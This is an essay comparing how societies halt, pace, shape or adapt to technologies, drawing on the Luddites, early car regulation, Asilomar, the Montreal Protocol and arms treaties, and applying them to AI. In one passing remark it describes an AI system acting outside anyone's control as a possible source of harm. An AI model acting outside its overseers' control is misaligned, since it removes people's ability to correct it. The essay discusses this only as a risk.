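# Resisting, shaping and adapting to new technology, from the Luddites to advanced AI

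## Halting, shaping and adapting: what each response does

When a new technology threatens harm, a society can respond in four broad ways. It can halt the technology by preventing people from developing or using it, either temporarily (a moratorium or pause) or permanently (a ban). It can pace the technology by slowing the growth of its capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work and the rest of society have time to keep up. It can shape the technology by changing which version manufacturers build or the terms on which people use it. Or it can adapt, which means accepting what the technology can do and who has it, and adjusting the rest of society to reduce the damage. Governments, firms and workers argued over these choices during the Industrial Revolution and are doing so again over artificial intelligence (AI).

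"Luddite" is a common insult in that argument. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, but the word is now used for more or less anyone the speaker thinks is against technology. In Northeastern Global News' *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intelligence?*, the sociologist Steven Vallas calls it "a cudgel used to tarnish critics of technology". In NPR's *Get with the times* (2026), David Friedberg, a technology investor who advises the White House, dismissed the prediction that AI will destroy jobs as "a Luddite idea". According to The Conversation's *What's a Luddite?*, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Bill Gates shared a nomination for a "Luddite Award" in December 2015 because they had raised concerns about the dangers of AI.

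Friedberg was disputing a forecast, and the award mocked a warning. Evidence can often show whether a forecast or a warning is right. But calling someone a Luddite also implies that halting and pacing are unreasonable whatever the forecast, so a sensible person will discuss only shaping and adapting, or in harsher versions only adapting. Brian Merchant, a journalist who wrote a history of the Luddites and counts himself as one, told NPR that the real Luddites objected to the use of technology to exploit people, not to the machines. On Merchant's reading, the people who gave resistance its bad name wanted to shape the terms on which the machines were used.

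### Where each response acts

The differences between the four responses are easier to see by tracing a single harm. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five links: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Its running example is spear phishing, the sending of fraudulent emails tailored to one recipient. A company develops a general-purpose language model, which then diffuses, meaning that it becomes available to various users. A criminal uses it to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. One employee falls for an email and the criminal gets into the manufacturer's files, which is the initial harm. The criminal then sells the files to a foreign state, the state copies a weapon, and the resulting deaths are the impact.

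The chain also covers accidents, where nobody intends harm, and extends to cases with no user, such as an AI system that acts outside anyone's control. Bernardi and colleagues note that "operation" would be a better name than "use" for the third link in those cases.

Halting acts early in the chain. If nobody develops the capability, nothing can diffuse. If a law forbids its sale or use, the capability may still exist in a laboratory or another country, but few people can do anything with it. Pacing also acts on development, but it affects only the timing of a capability's arrival. Shaping acts on both development and diffusion, and lets the technology through in an altered form. An AI developer might train a model to refuse requests for fraudulent emails, or keep the model on its own servers instead of publishing it for download, so that it can cut off customers who break the rules.

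Adaptation acts on the last three links without changing the model. The arms manufacturer can hide its employees' contact details, so that criminals have fewer people to write to. It can train staff to spot suspicious emails and let only a handful of them open sensitive files. It can also plant false documents on its servers, so that a successful thief takes false information along with the real secrets. Bernardi and colleagues call these three kinds of measure avoidance, defence and remedy.

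They group everything that acts on the first two links as "capability-modifying" interventions, and compare the split to the one in climate policy between cutting emissions (mitigation) and building sea walls (adaptation). The comparison is good, but the class is very broad. It includes both a permanent ban and a rule about warning labels, and people who would strongly oppose the ban may not object to the label. The class is therefore divided further into halting, pacing and shaping.

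A measure taken early in the chain covers every harm further down, including harms nobody has thought of yet, but it also restricts good uses. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a developer who removes knowledge of virology from an AI model. This might hinder a bioterrorist, and it would also hinder students and the scientists who fight disease. Late measures leave the good uses in place, but somebody has to foresee or notice each path to harm and block it separately.

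### Mixed policies, and two meanings of "accommodate"

Most actual policies do more than one of these things. In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a small group of users and widens access step by step. This is a form of shaping, because it changes the terms on which people can get the model, but Bernardi and colleagues recommend it chiefly because it gives everyone else more time to adapt. New York moved closer in June 2026 to enacting a pause on new data centres, NPR reported. The pause would halt their construction in one state, but its effect on AI, if any, would be closer to pacing, since developers could still build elsewhere.

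The vocabulary of adapting also causes some confusion. People who reject resistance often say that society should "accommodate" or "respond to" a new technology. This can mean helping people adjust. If AI takes over a person's work, a government could pay for retraining or replace the lost income; Bernardi and colleagues point out that compensation larger than the old wage would leave the worker better off, at least financially. Accommodating can also mean telling the worker that the change is coming and that complaining is useless. Only the first is adaptation in the sense of the chain, because it makes a link less harmful, while the second leaves the harm unchanged and asks the worker to put up with it. A speaker can switch between these meanings without noticing, so when someone calls for accommodation, it helps to ask who will adjust and who will pay.

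### The motor car

The car has been around long enough to show all of this at work.

Britain at first came close to halting the car by accident. The Locomotives Act of 1865 limited self-propelled vehicles to 4 miles per hour in the country and 2 in towns, as Snopes' *Walter Arnold, January 1896* recounts, and required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of them. Parliament had in mind heavy steam engines that hauled ploughs and wagons between farms. It dropped the flag in 1878, according to Motor Sport Magazine's *Red flag*, years before the first cars appeared on British roads, so the familiar picture of a flag-bearer walking in front of an early motorist is mostly wrong. But the speed limits and the duty to have someone walk in front remained, and when cars began to arrive from France and Germany in the 1890s, the law classed them as locomotives.

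A speed limit is formally a case of shaping, because it sets a condition on use, but a limit of 4 miles per hour came close to halting the car. A traction engine was still useful at walking pace, whereas a car held to that speed lost most of its purpose. Supporters of reform complained, with some justification, that the law in practice prohibited motoring.

The UK Parliament's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* is a good example of a mixed policy. It freed vehicles under three tons from old restrictions that had amounted to a near-ban, provided that they were built to emit no visible smoke or vapour. The Act also shaped how vehicles were made and used. It set a new speed limit of 14 miles per hour, which a government board could lower, and let the board regulate how vehicles were constructed. Every vehicle had to carry a bell or similar device, and a lamp after dark. The Act kept a power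 to halt vehicles in particular places by letting councils bar them from weak bridges.

Much of what came later was adaptation. A pedestrian crossing, for example, changes the street but not the car. Driving licences are harder to classify. A century ago, British drivers needed no lessons or test, only a paper licence that cost the equivalent of about 25 pence, according to Our World in Data's *How Great Britain reduced motor vehicle deaths 22-fold over 75 years* (2025). A licence that anyone can buy hardly limits who drives, but the authorities can take it away from a dangerous driver. Once drivers must pass a test to get one, the licence starts to restrict access to the technology itself, which is closer to shaping.

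Insurance acts after a crash, spreading the cost without healing the injuries. Crashes cost the United States $340 billion in 2019, and people who were not in them bore about three-quarters of that, mainly through insurance premiums, taxes and congestion, according to *Traffic Crashes Cost America $340 Billion in 2019*, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency. Emergency care also acts after a crash, and it is still improving. NHTSA now supports ambulance crews who give blood transfusions before a patient reaches hospital. Its *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, from November 2026, cites research in which these transfusions cut deaths among severely bleeding patients by 37%.

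Shaping of the car itself came late in the United States, where the first federal vehicle safety standard took effect in 1968. The standards now cover many features, including seat belts, airbags, door latches and children's seats. Bernardi and colleagues mention the airbag as a technology that helps society adapt, but it counts as shaping on the definitions above because it changes the car itself. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve cars before manufacturers build them; it sets the standards and can order a recall when a vehicle falls short. In *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, NHTSA estimates that its standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. The agency was assessing its own work, but the total would still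 be large even if the estimate were much too high.

American roads became far safer per mile over the whole period. The figures up to 2024 come from the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026), and the 2025 estimate comes from the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026).

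| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,253 | 24.08 |
| 1929 | 29,592 | 14.97 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1972 | 55,600 | 4.41 |
| 2000 | 41,945 | 1.53 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 36,640 | 1.10 |

A mile of driving in 1921 was about 22 times as deadly as a mile in 2025. It is hard to say which response caused the decline. The death rate fell by 78% between 1921 and 1967, before any federal vehicle standard existed, and then by another 79% up to 2025. Better roads, more experienced drivers and better medicine must account for some of both declines. But the rate rose from 4.92 in 1961 to 5.50 in 1966, and began falling again around the time the standards came in. That fits the view that adaptation alone could no longer easily reduce deaths, though the timing doesn't prove it.

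Someone deciding whether to make a trip should look at the risk per mile, but a society judging how well it has coped with the car should also look at deaths per person, because the extra driving is itself a result of adopting the car. *Motor-Vehicle Safety*, from the US public health agency CDC, presents the decline in deaths per mile as a success of twentieth-century public health. But Americans were driving ten times as many miles by the end of the century as in 1925, so the death rate per person in 1997 was almost exactly what it had been in 1921, as the broadcaster PBS noted.

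By either measure, the improvement took decades. The yearly deaths in the Federal Highway Administration's table add up to about 1.6 million before 1968 and just over 4 million in total by the end of 2024. Deaths peaked in 1972, more than seventy years after the count began. The death rate also rose from 1.11 in 2019 to 1.38 in 2021 before falling again.

The United States had time to learn this slowly because cars kill a few people at a time, in separate crashes. Each crash leaves evidence for engineers, insurers and legislators to study, and no crash could prevent the country from trying something better the next year. This may not be true of every technology.

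### Whether there is a choice at all

All of this assumes that societies can choose, and many people doubt it. Technological determinism is the belief that nobody can choose a technology's course: if engineers can build a thing, someone will build it, and everyone else will have to live with the result. To a determinist, halting is futile and pacing merely puts off the day. "Accommodate" then tends to mean "accept". The word "Luddite" draws much of its force from this belief, since resistance looks silliest when it could never have worked. (There is a separate argument against halting, that the benefits of the technology outweigh its harms. It doesn't need determinism, and one can only answer it case by case.)

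The history of the car only partly supports technological determinism. Britain held the car back for a few years with laws written for other purposes, but it could not hold back France or Germany, and the fear of falling behind them helped to end the restrictions. Determinism explains the form of the car less well. American cars had no federal safety standard until 1968, but engineering did not dictate that date, and legislators could have acted in 1938 or not at all.

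The car is only one example, and in some ways an easy one, so it cannot settle the general question. When has halting a technology worked, and what kept the ban in place once rivals had a reason to break it? What does shaping involve, who gets to do it, and how early do they have to start? When is adaptation enough, given that adapting to cars took most of a century and the most serious risks from AI may leave much less time to learn?

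## What the Luddites did and what it achieved

The Luddites were workers who broke machines in the English Midlands and north between 1811 and 1816. They came from different trades and had different complaints, and only some wanted to get rid of a machine altogether. People who say that resisting technology is futile usually have the Luddites in mind.

A bad economy made all their complaints more urgent. Britain's trade war with Napoleon had led the United States to close its ports to British ships in 1809, which hurt the makers of cotton and woollen cloth, and poor harvests in 1810 and 1811 raised food prices. The different trades also signed threatening letters to employers with the same name, Ned Ludd, supposedly an apprentice knitter who flattened his machine with a hammer when told to "square his needles". In *‘Engines of Mischief’*, the historian Adrian Randall (2006) follows the name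 from region to region and finds a different dispute in each.

### Three trades

The first attacks came from framework knitters, who made stockings in the villages around Nottingham. Most of them rented their hand-powered knitting frames and worked for merchants called hosiers, who paid by the piece. Some hosiers had begun to use wide frames, which produced a flat sheet of knitted cloth, to make cheap stockings that workers cut out and sewed up at the back. These "cut-ups" took less skill to make and undercut stockings knitted in one piece. The wide frame was not new, and knitters had never objected to its use for making pantaloons, but they resented the cut-ups. They also resented falling piece rates, payment in goods instead of money, and the growing number of women and apprentices in the trade.

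The knitters began cautiously early in 1811, when some of them broke into workshops in the village of Arnold and removed a few wires from the frames that made cut-ups. This stopped the frames without ruining them. The hosiers would not compromise, and on 11 March a crowd broke fifty frames. Two weeks later the hosiers met and recommended a return to the old prices. That held for the summer, but trade worsened and the attacks resumed in November. More agreements followed, but nobody could enforce them on hosiers who refused to join, and in a single week at the end of January 1812 the knitters destroyed nearly a hundred frames. They then formed a committee and petitioned Parliament to regulate the trade. The House of Lords rejected their bill in July.

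Yorkshire's croppers had already tried to protect their trade through the law and failed. Croppers finished woollen cloth by raising its surface and trimming it with heavy hand shears. The gig mill could raise the surface and the shearing frame could trim it. Old statutes regulated the trade, but Parliament repealed them in 1809 after manufacturers campaigned against them. From February 1812, bands of men with blackened faces went round the workshops near Huddersfield and smashed the shearing frames. By early April, most of the small masters who had bought frames had lost them or taken them down.

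The large mills were much harder to attack. In mid-April William Cartwright and a few soldiers held his fortified mill at Rawfolds against a large party of Luddites, two of whom died of their wounds. Luddites shot at Cartwright a few days later and missed. They then killed another mill owner, William Horsfall, as he rode home from market.

Weavers in Lancashire and Cheshire opposed the steam-powered loom, which became worth using for coarse cotton only around 1811. They had asked manufacturers to limit its use, without success. Their attacks overlapped with food riots and radical politics, so it is hard to say how much of the unrest was about looms, though some of it certainly was. In April 1812 a crowd of more than 3,000 destroyed the looms at a mill near Stockport. The defenders of a mill at Middleton killed five rioters, and four days later another crowd burned down a mill at Westhoughton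 that held some 170 steam looms.

The government treated all this as close to insurrection. A law of 1788 already punished frame-breaking with up to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony, and in March 1812 Parliament made it a capital crime. The new Act was poorly suited to catching offenders. Nottingham's town clerk had warned that his informers would stop talking if their evidence could get a man hanged. The Act also covered only machines used in framework knitting. When the Nottinghamshire court met that month, it had to use the older law, and it transported five men.

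The hangings took place in the north, under other laws. Courts hanged eight people at Lancaster in 1812, some of them for food riots, and seventeen at York in January 1813. The army probably did more than the courts to end the attacks. In *The machine breakers* (1952), the historian Eric Hobsbawm puts the force at 12,000 soldiers, far more than Wellington took to Portugal and Spain in 1808. But one official, Earl Fitzwilliam, told the Home Office in July 1812, in his *Report of Luddite activity in Yorkshire, 1812*, that the country was not in the "alarming state" people had supposed.

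Smaller outbreaks continued in the Midlands until 1816, when raiders destroyed more than fifty lace machines at John Heathcoat's factory in Loughborough. Heathcoat moved his business to Devon.

### What the machine breakers wanted

The oldest explanation is that the Luddites feared progress. Randall blames Victorian admirers of industry for this view, and Hobsbawm was still arguing in 1952 against a recent book that had called Luddism "pointless" and "frenzied".

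Hobsbawm described much machine breaking as "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters worked in scattered cottages and had no strike fund, so a strike was difficult to organise and easy to break. A hosier who owned the frames could rent them to someone else. But nobody could work on a smashed frame, and replacing it was expensive. Workers had used the method for decades without objecting to machinery itself. Coal miners in Northumberland burned pit-head equipment in the 1740s and won a sizeable pay rise. Hobsbawm accepted that other workers did oppose labour-saving machines, but thought their resistance was surprisingly weak.

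E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), set out to rescue the Luddites and other losers of the period from "the enormous condescension of posterity". Historians in this tradition see the Luddites as defenders of customary rights, the rules on who could do a job, how, and at what price. The knitters themselves invoked such rights in a declaration of January 1812, which the Marxists Internet Archive reproduces as *A Luddite Manifesto in Nottinghamshire*. They claimed that a charter from Charles II empowered them to destroy frames that made fraudulent goods.

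More recent writers emphasize power. *We should all be Luddites* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, draws on Brian Merchant's history of the movement and argues that the Luddites feared machines' effects on people and cared about who controlled the terms of change.

The best evidence for choosing between these readings is what the Luddites broke and what they spared. If they simply feared machines, they would have smashed whatever was new. If they were bargaining, they would have spared employers who agreed to their terms. If they were defending custom, they would have broken even old machines that were used for bad practices.

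In the Midlands the evidence favours bargaining and custom. When knitters forced their way into one hosier's house in November 1811, they smashed every wide frame and left the standard ones. They published the names of firms that had signed a price agreement, which implied that those firms were now safe. A local newspaper explained that they broke frames "not for being upon any new construction" but because of the shoddy goods made on them. (Custom had a less attractive side too, since the knitters also broke some frames because women worked on them.)

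In Yorkshire, by contrast, the croppers' letters told owners to take the shearing frames down, and did not offer to spare them in return for better pay. At one workshop the croppers smashed a shearing frame that the frightened owner had already dismantled, and left his hand shears undamaged. They chose their targets carefully, but they were still trying to get rid of a machine. Informers reported that the Lancashire weavers likewise wanted to get rid of the steam loom.

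So the knitters were mostly trying to shape how employers used a machine, while the croppers and weavers were trying to halt one. Merchant's claim that the Luddites objected to exploitation and not to machines fits the Nottingham knitters well but the Huddersfield croppers less well. In *We Can Do Better than Luddism*, Henry Snow (2026) argues that many machine breakers of the period do appear hostile to the technology itself, but that this is hard to separate from hostility to its effects, because they had only ever met the technology as something employers used against them.

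### Whether they were right about their losses

The croppers were right to fear for their trade, which disappeared within a generation. By one count from 1817, about 1,170 of Yorkshire's 3,378 croppers had no work and another 1,445 had only part-time work.

Handloom weavers did almost as badly, though the steam loom was only part of the cause. A weaver who might have earned six shillings a day in 1792 earned less than six shillings a week by 1826, working sixteen-hour days. That year, a quarter of Bolton's 6,000 handloom weavers were out of work and another quarter were on half work. But piece rates were already falling in 1811, when the steam loom had only just become practical. Weaving was fairly easy to learn, and too many people had taken it up during the boom years. The steam loom then ended any chance of wages recovering.

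Hand spinners had lost their work to machines a generation earlier, in the late eighteenth century. Spinning had been the main paid work for women and children in much of the countryside. The economic historians Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider have found that hand spinners earned very little, but poor households depended on that income, and many villages had no factory work to replace it.

Workers in general also gained little for a long time. The economic historian Robert Allen calls this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory towns in the 1840s. On Allen's figures, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. Real wages then grew faster than output for the rest of the century, but a cropper who was thirty in 1812 would have been nearly sixty when that began.

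None of this contradicts economists' rejection of the "Luddite fallacy", the belief that labour-saving machines must leave an economy with permanently fewer jobs. The belief ignores what happens to the money saved. When a machine makes cloth cheaper, people buy more cloth or spend the difference on other things, and somebody has to make what they buy. Over two centuries of mechanisation, new work appeared roughly as fast as old work disappeared.

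But total employment can stay the same while particular workers lose out. Suppose that 100 weavers on 20 shillings a week lose their work, and that a factory in another town creates 100 jobs at 12 shillings and prefers to hire teenagers. Total employment has not changed, but the weavers have lost their trade, and most will never get back to their old pay. If wages double forty years later, their grandchildren will benefit. David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, accepted in 1821 that replacing labour with machinery was "often very injurious" to workers as a class.

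The Luddites did not need the fallacy, because the croppers only had to claim that England would run out of jobs for croppers, not for everyone. The standard reply to the fallacy also assumes that people can still do some other work better or more cheaply than machines. That assumption held for the shearing frame, but it is less safe for AI, which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has called "a general labor substitute for humans" (quoted in John Nichols, *As AI Breathes Down Our Necks, It's Time for a Luddite Renaissance*, 2026).

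### Whether machine breaking worked

Machine breaking often worked for a while. The knitters won two rounds of higher prices in 1811, and the small masters of Yorkshire did not try to bring back their shearing frames in 1812. After the attacks at Middleton, the mill's owners announced they would stop using their power looms. Hobsbawm writes that shearmen in Wiltshire, who had rioted in 1802, kept the machines out of Trowbridge until the war with France ended.

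These gains did not last. Even if the croppers cleared every small workshop of frames, a few fortified mills that kept theirs could finish cloth more cheaply, and the small masters would have to mechanise again or close. The croppers would have had to keep frames out of almost every mill by force, indefinitely, against employers backed by the army. The number of shearing frames in Yorkshire reportedly rose from about 100 in 1806 to more than 1,400 by 1817.

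The farm labourers of southern and eastern England did better in 1830. Threshing, beating grain loose from its husks, had provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. Between 1830 and 1832 labourers took part in more than 3,000 riots under the name of another imaginary leader, Captain Swing. They attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The courts passed 252 death sentences, though they carried out only nineteen.

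Some economic historians, including Joel Mokyr, have argued that fear of machines played a much smaller part in both the Luddite and the Swing riots than people think. In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth tested this for the Swing riots. They located threshing machines through notices of farm sales and makers' advertisements in sixty regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830, and through official farming surveys, then matched the results to records of riots in 9,674 parishes. Parishes with a known machine had a 26.1% chance of a riot, compared with 13.6% for parishes without one.

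That gap could be misleading, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, or something else about a parish may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type, which affected whether farmers had reason to own a machine but had nothing to do with the local mood. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which was harder to grow on heavy British clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines, and about half as many riots, as parishes with none. Heavy soil made no detectable difference to unrest before 1830, as one would expect if machines were the link between soil and riots.

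By this method, each extra machine led to more than six extra riots, compared with about 0.4 in the simpler comparison. The larger number is hard to take literally, since the average parish had only 0.3 riots. But the newspapers missed most of the machines. Only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a threshing machine had one advertised, so each machine in the data probably represents several real ones. The evidence that machines increased rioting is stronger than the estimate of how much, and it makes it difficult to argue that the machines were just a convenient target.

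The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where a labourer could leave and look for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which poor families had kept a cow or some sheep. Caprettini and Voth treat these comparisons as suggestive, because the soil method has too little data in the smaller groups. The comparisons fit the view that people tolerate a machine more readily when they have something else to live on.

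The riots also seem to have delayed the spread of the machines. Hobsbawm thought that the labourers of 1830 had been the most effective machine breakers of all, since threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale". *Rage against the machines* (2018), Caprettini and Voth's earlier summary of their work, reports that farmers near the riots avoided installing new machines afterwards, and that fewer inventors there took out patents. It estimates that a parish at an average distance from the riots went on to adopt 42% more labour-saving machinery than one that had seen a riot. This result deserves less weight than the finding about what caused the riots, because the main text of the 2020 article leaves it out.

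The labourers succeeded where the croppers failed partly because some farmers and magistrates helped them. Some farmers left their machines in the open for the rioters to destroy, and so many magistrates advised farmers to stop using the machines that the Home Secretary, Lord Melbourne, sent a circular telling magistrates to protect them like any other property. Hobsbawm could not say how much of the delay in mechanisation was due to the labourers and how much to employers who had never much wanted the machines. A farmer who threshed by hand was also in less danger than a cloth finisher who cropped by hand, because a neighbour's threshing machine would not quickly put him out of business. Even so, the labourers soon lost the wage increases they had gained, and threshing was eventually mechanised.

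### The name, and another way to organise

Some people have recently begun to use "Luddite" as a compliment. Students have founded neo-Luddite clubs, and the Wall Street Journal declared 2026 "Hot Luddite Summer", according to Northeastern Global News. Brookings says that being a Luddite today means refusing to believe that technology's course is inevitable. The word is still used as a criticism, too. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centres in December 2025, a Washington Post editorial said the idea "would make the Luddites look good", and Sanders replied that he was not a Luddite. Nichols, who recounts the exchange, thinks there would have been no shame in being one.

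The people reclaiming the Luddite name mostly keep the original grievance but not the machine-breaking, which Nichols says has little relevance now. That is sensible, but it also simplifies the history. Their essays describe Luddites who wanted a say in how employers used machines, as the knitters did, and almost entirely leave out the croppers who wanted the machines gone.

Snow thinks that workers facing AI should take the shipwright John Gast as their model instead. The royal dockyard at Portsmouth dismissed Gast in 1797, and he found work in the private yards on the Thames. By then, managers had broken up much of the shipwrights' old way of working, partly by bringing in machinery, and Gast did not try to restore it. He turned mutual aid societies into an early shipbuilding union and defended it before Parliament. He also helped to develop Mechanics' Institutes, where working people could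 study science and politics, and campaigned for a wider vote. Snow links this work to the electoral reform of 1832 and eventually to national healthcare.

That is a lot to credit to one movement, and the shipwrights who had lost their old independence did not get it back. The Luddites used peaceful methods too. The National Archives' *Record revealed* lists petitions, public protests and letters to officials alongside the machine breaking, and the knitters got as far as a bill in Parliament at a time when the law banned most unions. Gast's members could also hurt their employers by striking, because the yards still could not build a wooden ship without shipwrights, an advantage the croppers had lost.

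## When societies have stopped a technology

The croppers could not keep shearing frames out of every mill, and the mills that kept theirs could undersell the rest. Many people expect any attempt to halt a technology to fail in the same way. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. The technology gives a large advantage to whoever has it.
2. If some people hold back, rivals who want the advantage will build it anyway.
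3. So holding back affects who has the technology, and perhaps when, but not whether it exists.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, defend a strong version of this. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, so they have an interest in the conclusion, though that doesn't make it wrong. They point out that different people often invent the same thing independently at about the same time. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876, so the world would have had the telephone even if one of them had never worked on it. They also list restrictions that failed. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and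 gave up within five years.

The telephone is weak evidence about restraint, because nobody had asked Bell or Gray to stop. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes about the future of AI are largely disagreements about the history of technology, so it makes sense to look at cases where people did try to stop.

### Gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with DNA from a monkey virus that carried tumour genes. A colleague worried that the spliced DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, so Berg paused the work. By the summer of 1973 other researchers had put working genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*.

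In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments until an international conference could assess the danger. The letter had no legal force and many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission, likewise reports no known violations.

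The conference met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with rules. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out the principle in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that containment should match the estimated risk. Minimal-risk experiments needed little more than lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench, while high-risk ones needed airlocks, filtered air and showers on the way out. Researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. The conference deferred a few kinds of experiment, such as cloning DNA that came from highly dangerous microbes or contained toxin genes.

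The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into detailed guidelines in July 1976. It paid for most of the research and could withhold money from anyone who ignored them. The scientists had halted part of their field for about seven months, and after that they mostly shaped how it developed.

Cook-Deegan counts two known breaches of the later rules. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco cloned a rat insulin gene using a carrier molecule that an NIH committee had approved but the director had not yet certified. They had misunderstood the procedure, so they destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier, which was less safe. In 1980 a Los Angeles physician, Martin Cline, deliberately put recombinant DNA into two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy. He had to resign as head of his department and lost several grants.

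This is a difficult case for the inevitability argument. Gene splicing was obviously valuable, and laboratories were competing fiercely to use it. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how one of the experiments that alarmed biologists also encouraged entrepreneurs. Yet the rivals all waited, although they only had to wait for months and expected to resume. Cook-Deegan compares them to racing drivers, who will hold their positions for a few laps under a caution flag but would not accept a permanent limit on their engines.

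In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004), Berg himself doubts that the method would work for later disputes. The scientists at Asilomar had raised the alarm about their own work, and they settled on rules before anyone had organised a lasting opposition. Berg explains that later arguments, such as the one over embryonic stem cells, involve more money and deeper moral disagreement.

### CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were useful in refrigerators and aerosol cans, but they destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, which protects life on the ground from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to control them in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987. Every country eventually ratified it, and the controls are still in force.

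The ozone layer is slowly recovering. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that since about 2000, ozone-depleting substances above the Antarctic have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole. If current policies continue, it expects the ozone layer to recover fully across most of the world by 2040 and over the Antarctic around 2066.

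Old building insulation and landfills still release CFCs, as Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) reports. Factories also still use some ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials for other products, and more of these escape than scientists had expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes new research that found these emissions, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

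Manufacturers could switch to other chemicals, so nobody had to give up refrigeration. The first substitutes also damaged ozone, and governments phased those out too. The next ones, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), did not damage the ozone layer but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, as the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) explains. An amendment signed in 2016 now restricts them. World production of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), which also reports $174.5 million in approved funding to help 91 developing countries make the change.

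A country that breaks the treaty also has trouble hiding it, because the gases end up in air that anyone can sample. But someone has to take the samples, and in September 2026 the WMO warned that the monitoring network was shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

The Montreal Protocol is the clearest success among the four cases, but it doesn't refute the inevitability argument. People still had the cold food and working spray cans they valued, so a rival who kept making CFCs would have gained very little.

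### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans states from developing, producing, acquiring, transferring or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined and then broke it on a large scale, running a secret weapons programme into the early 1990s.

The convention has no system for checking whether members comply, although the equivalent treaty on chemical weapons does. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, attributes the difference to some powerful countries' belief that biological weapons were less effective than others they already had, which made them worry less about cheating. The ban was easier to agree on without a system of checks, but it was also easier to break.

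Trager still thinks the treaty did a lot of good. He notes that only Syria had recently claimed to possess biological weapons when he was writing, and that a scientist could not admit to working on them. The first point is weak evidence, since a state breaking the treaty would be unlikely to announce it. The second is stronger, because a secret programme will find it harder to recruit people and learn from outside work. Trager accepts that nobody can say with much confidence what states would have built without a treaty.

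Weapons that armies do want are harder to restrict. By December 2021, governments had discussed lethal autonomous weapons for eight years and agreed on almost nothing except ten more days of talks. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* reports that they agreed in November 2026 to start drafting rules but left open whether the rules would be binding.

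### Editing genes that children inherit

A change to the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo can pass to every later generation. Governments began restricting such changes well before anyone could make them reliably. Cook-Deegan found in 1997 that every country that had explicitly addressed them had restricted them. Germany made them a crime, and Britain set up a licensing authority and barred it from approving genetic changes to embryos. In the United States, the NIH committee said that it would not "at present" consider proposals, so it could reverse that position without a new law.

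By the 2010s CRISPR, a cheap and precise editing tool, had made the experiment much easier. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

It is hard to know how many other breaches there have been. Cook-Deegan wrote in 1997 that the National Advisory Board on Ethics and Reproduction had reliable information about a pregnancy after a related procedure, which replaces faulty genes outside the cell's nucleus. He had no direct information and did not know whether the woman was in the United States. Still, there is no sign of countries competing to edit their populations.

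Barnett and colleagues argue that human cloning, a similar case, proves little. A cloned or edited child takes decades to grow up, so a country that abstains loses nothing for a long time, and only about one generation has passed since cloning became feasible. This seems right, but it implies that a technology must bring large benefits quickly before rivals feel they must have it.

### Conditions that helped

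The four cases differ in several ways that seem to matter. The entries below are rough judgements.

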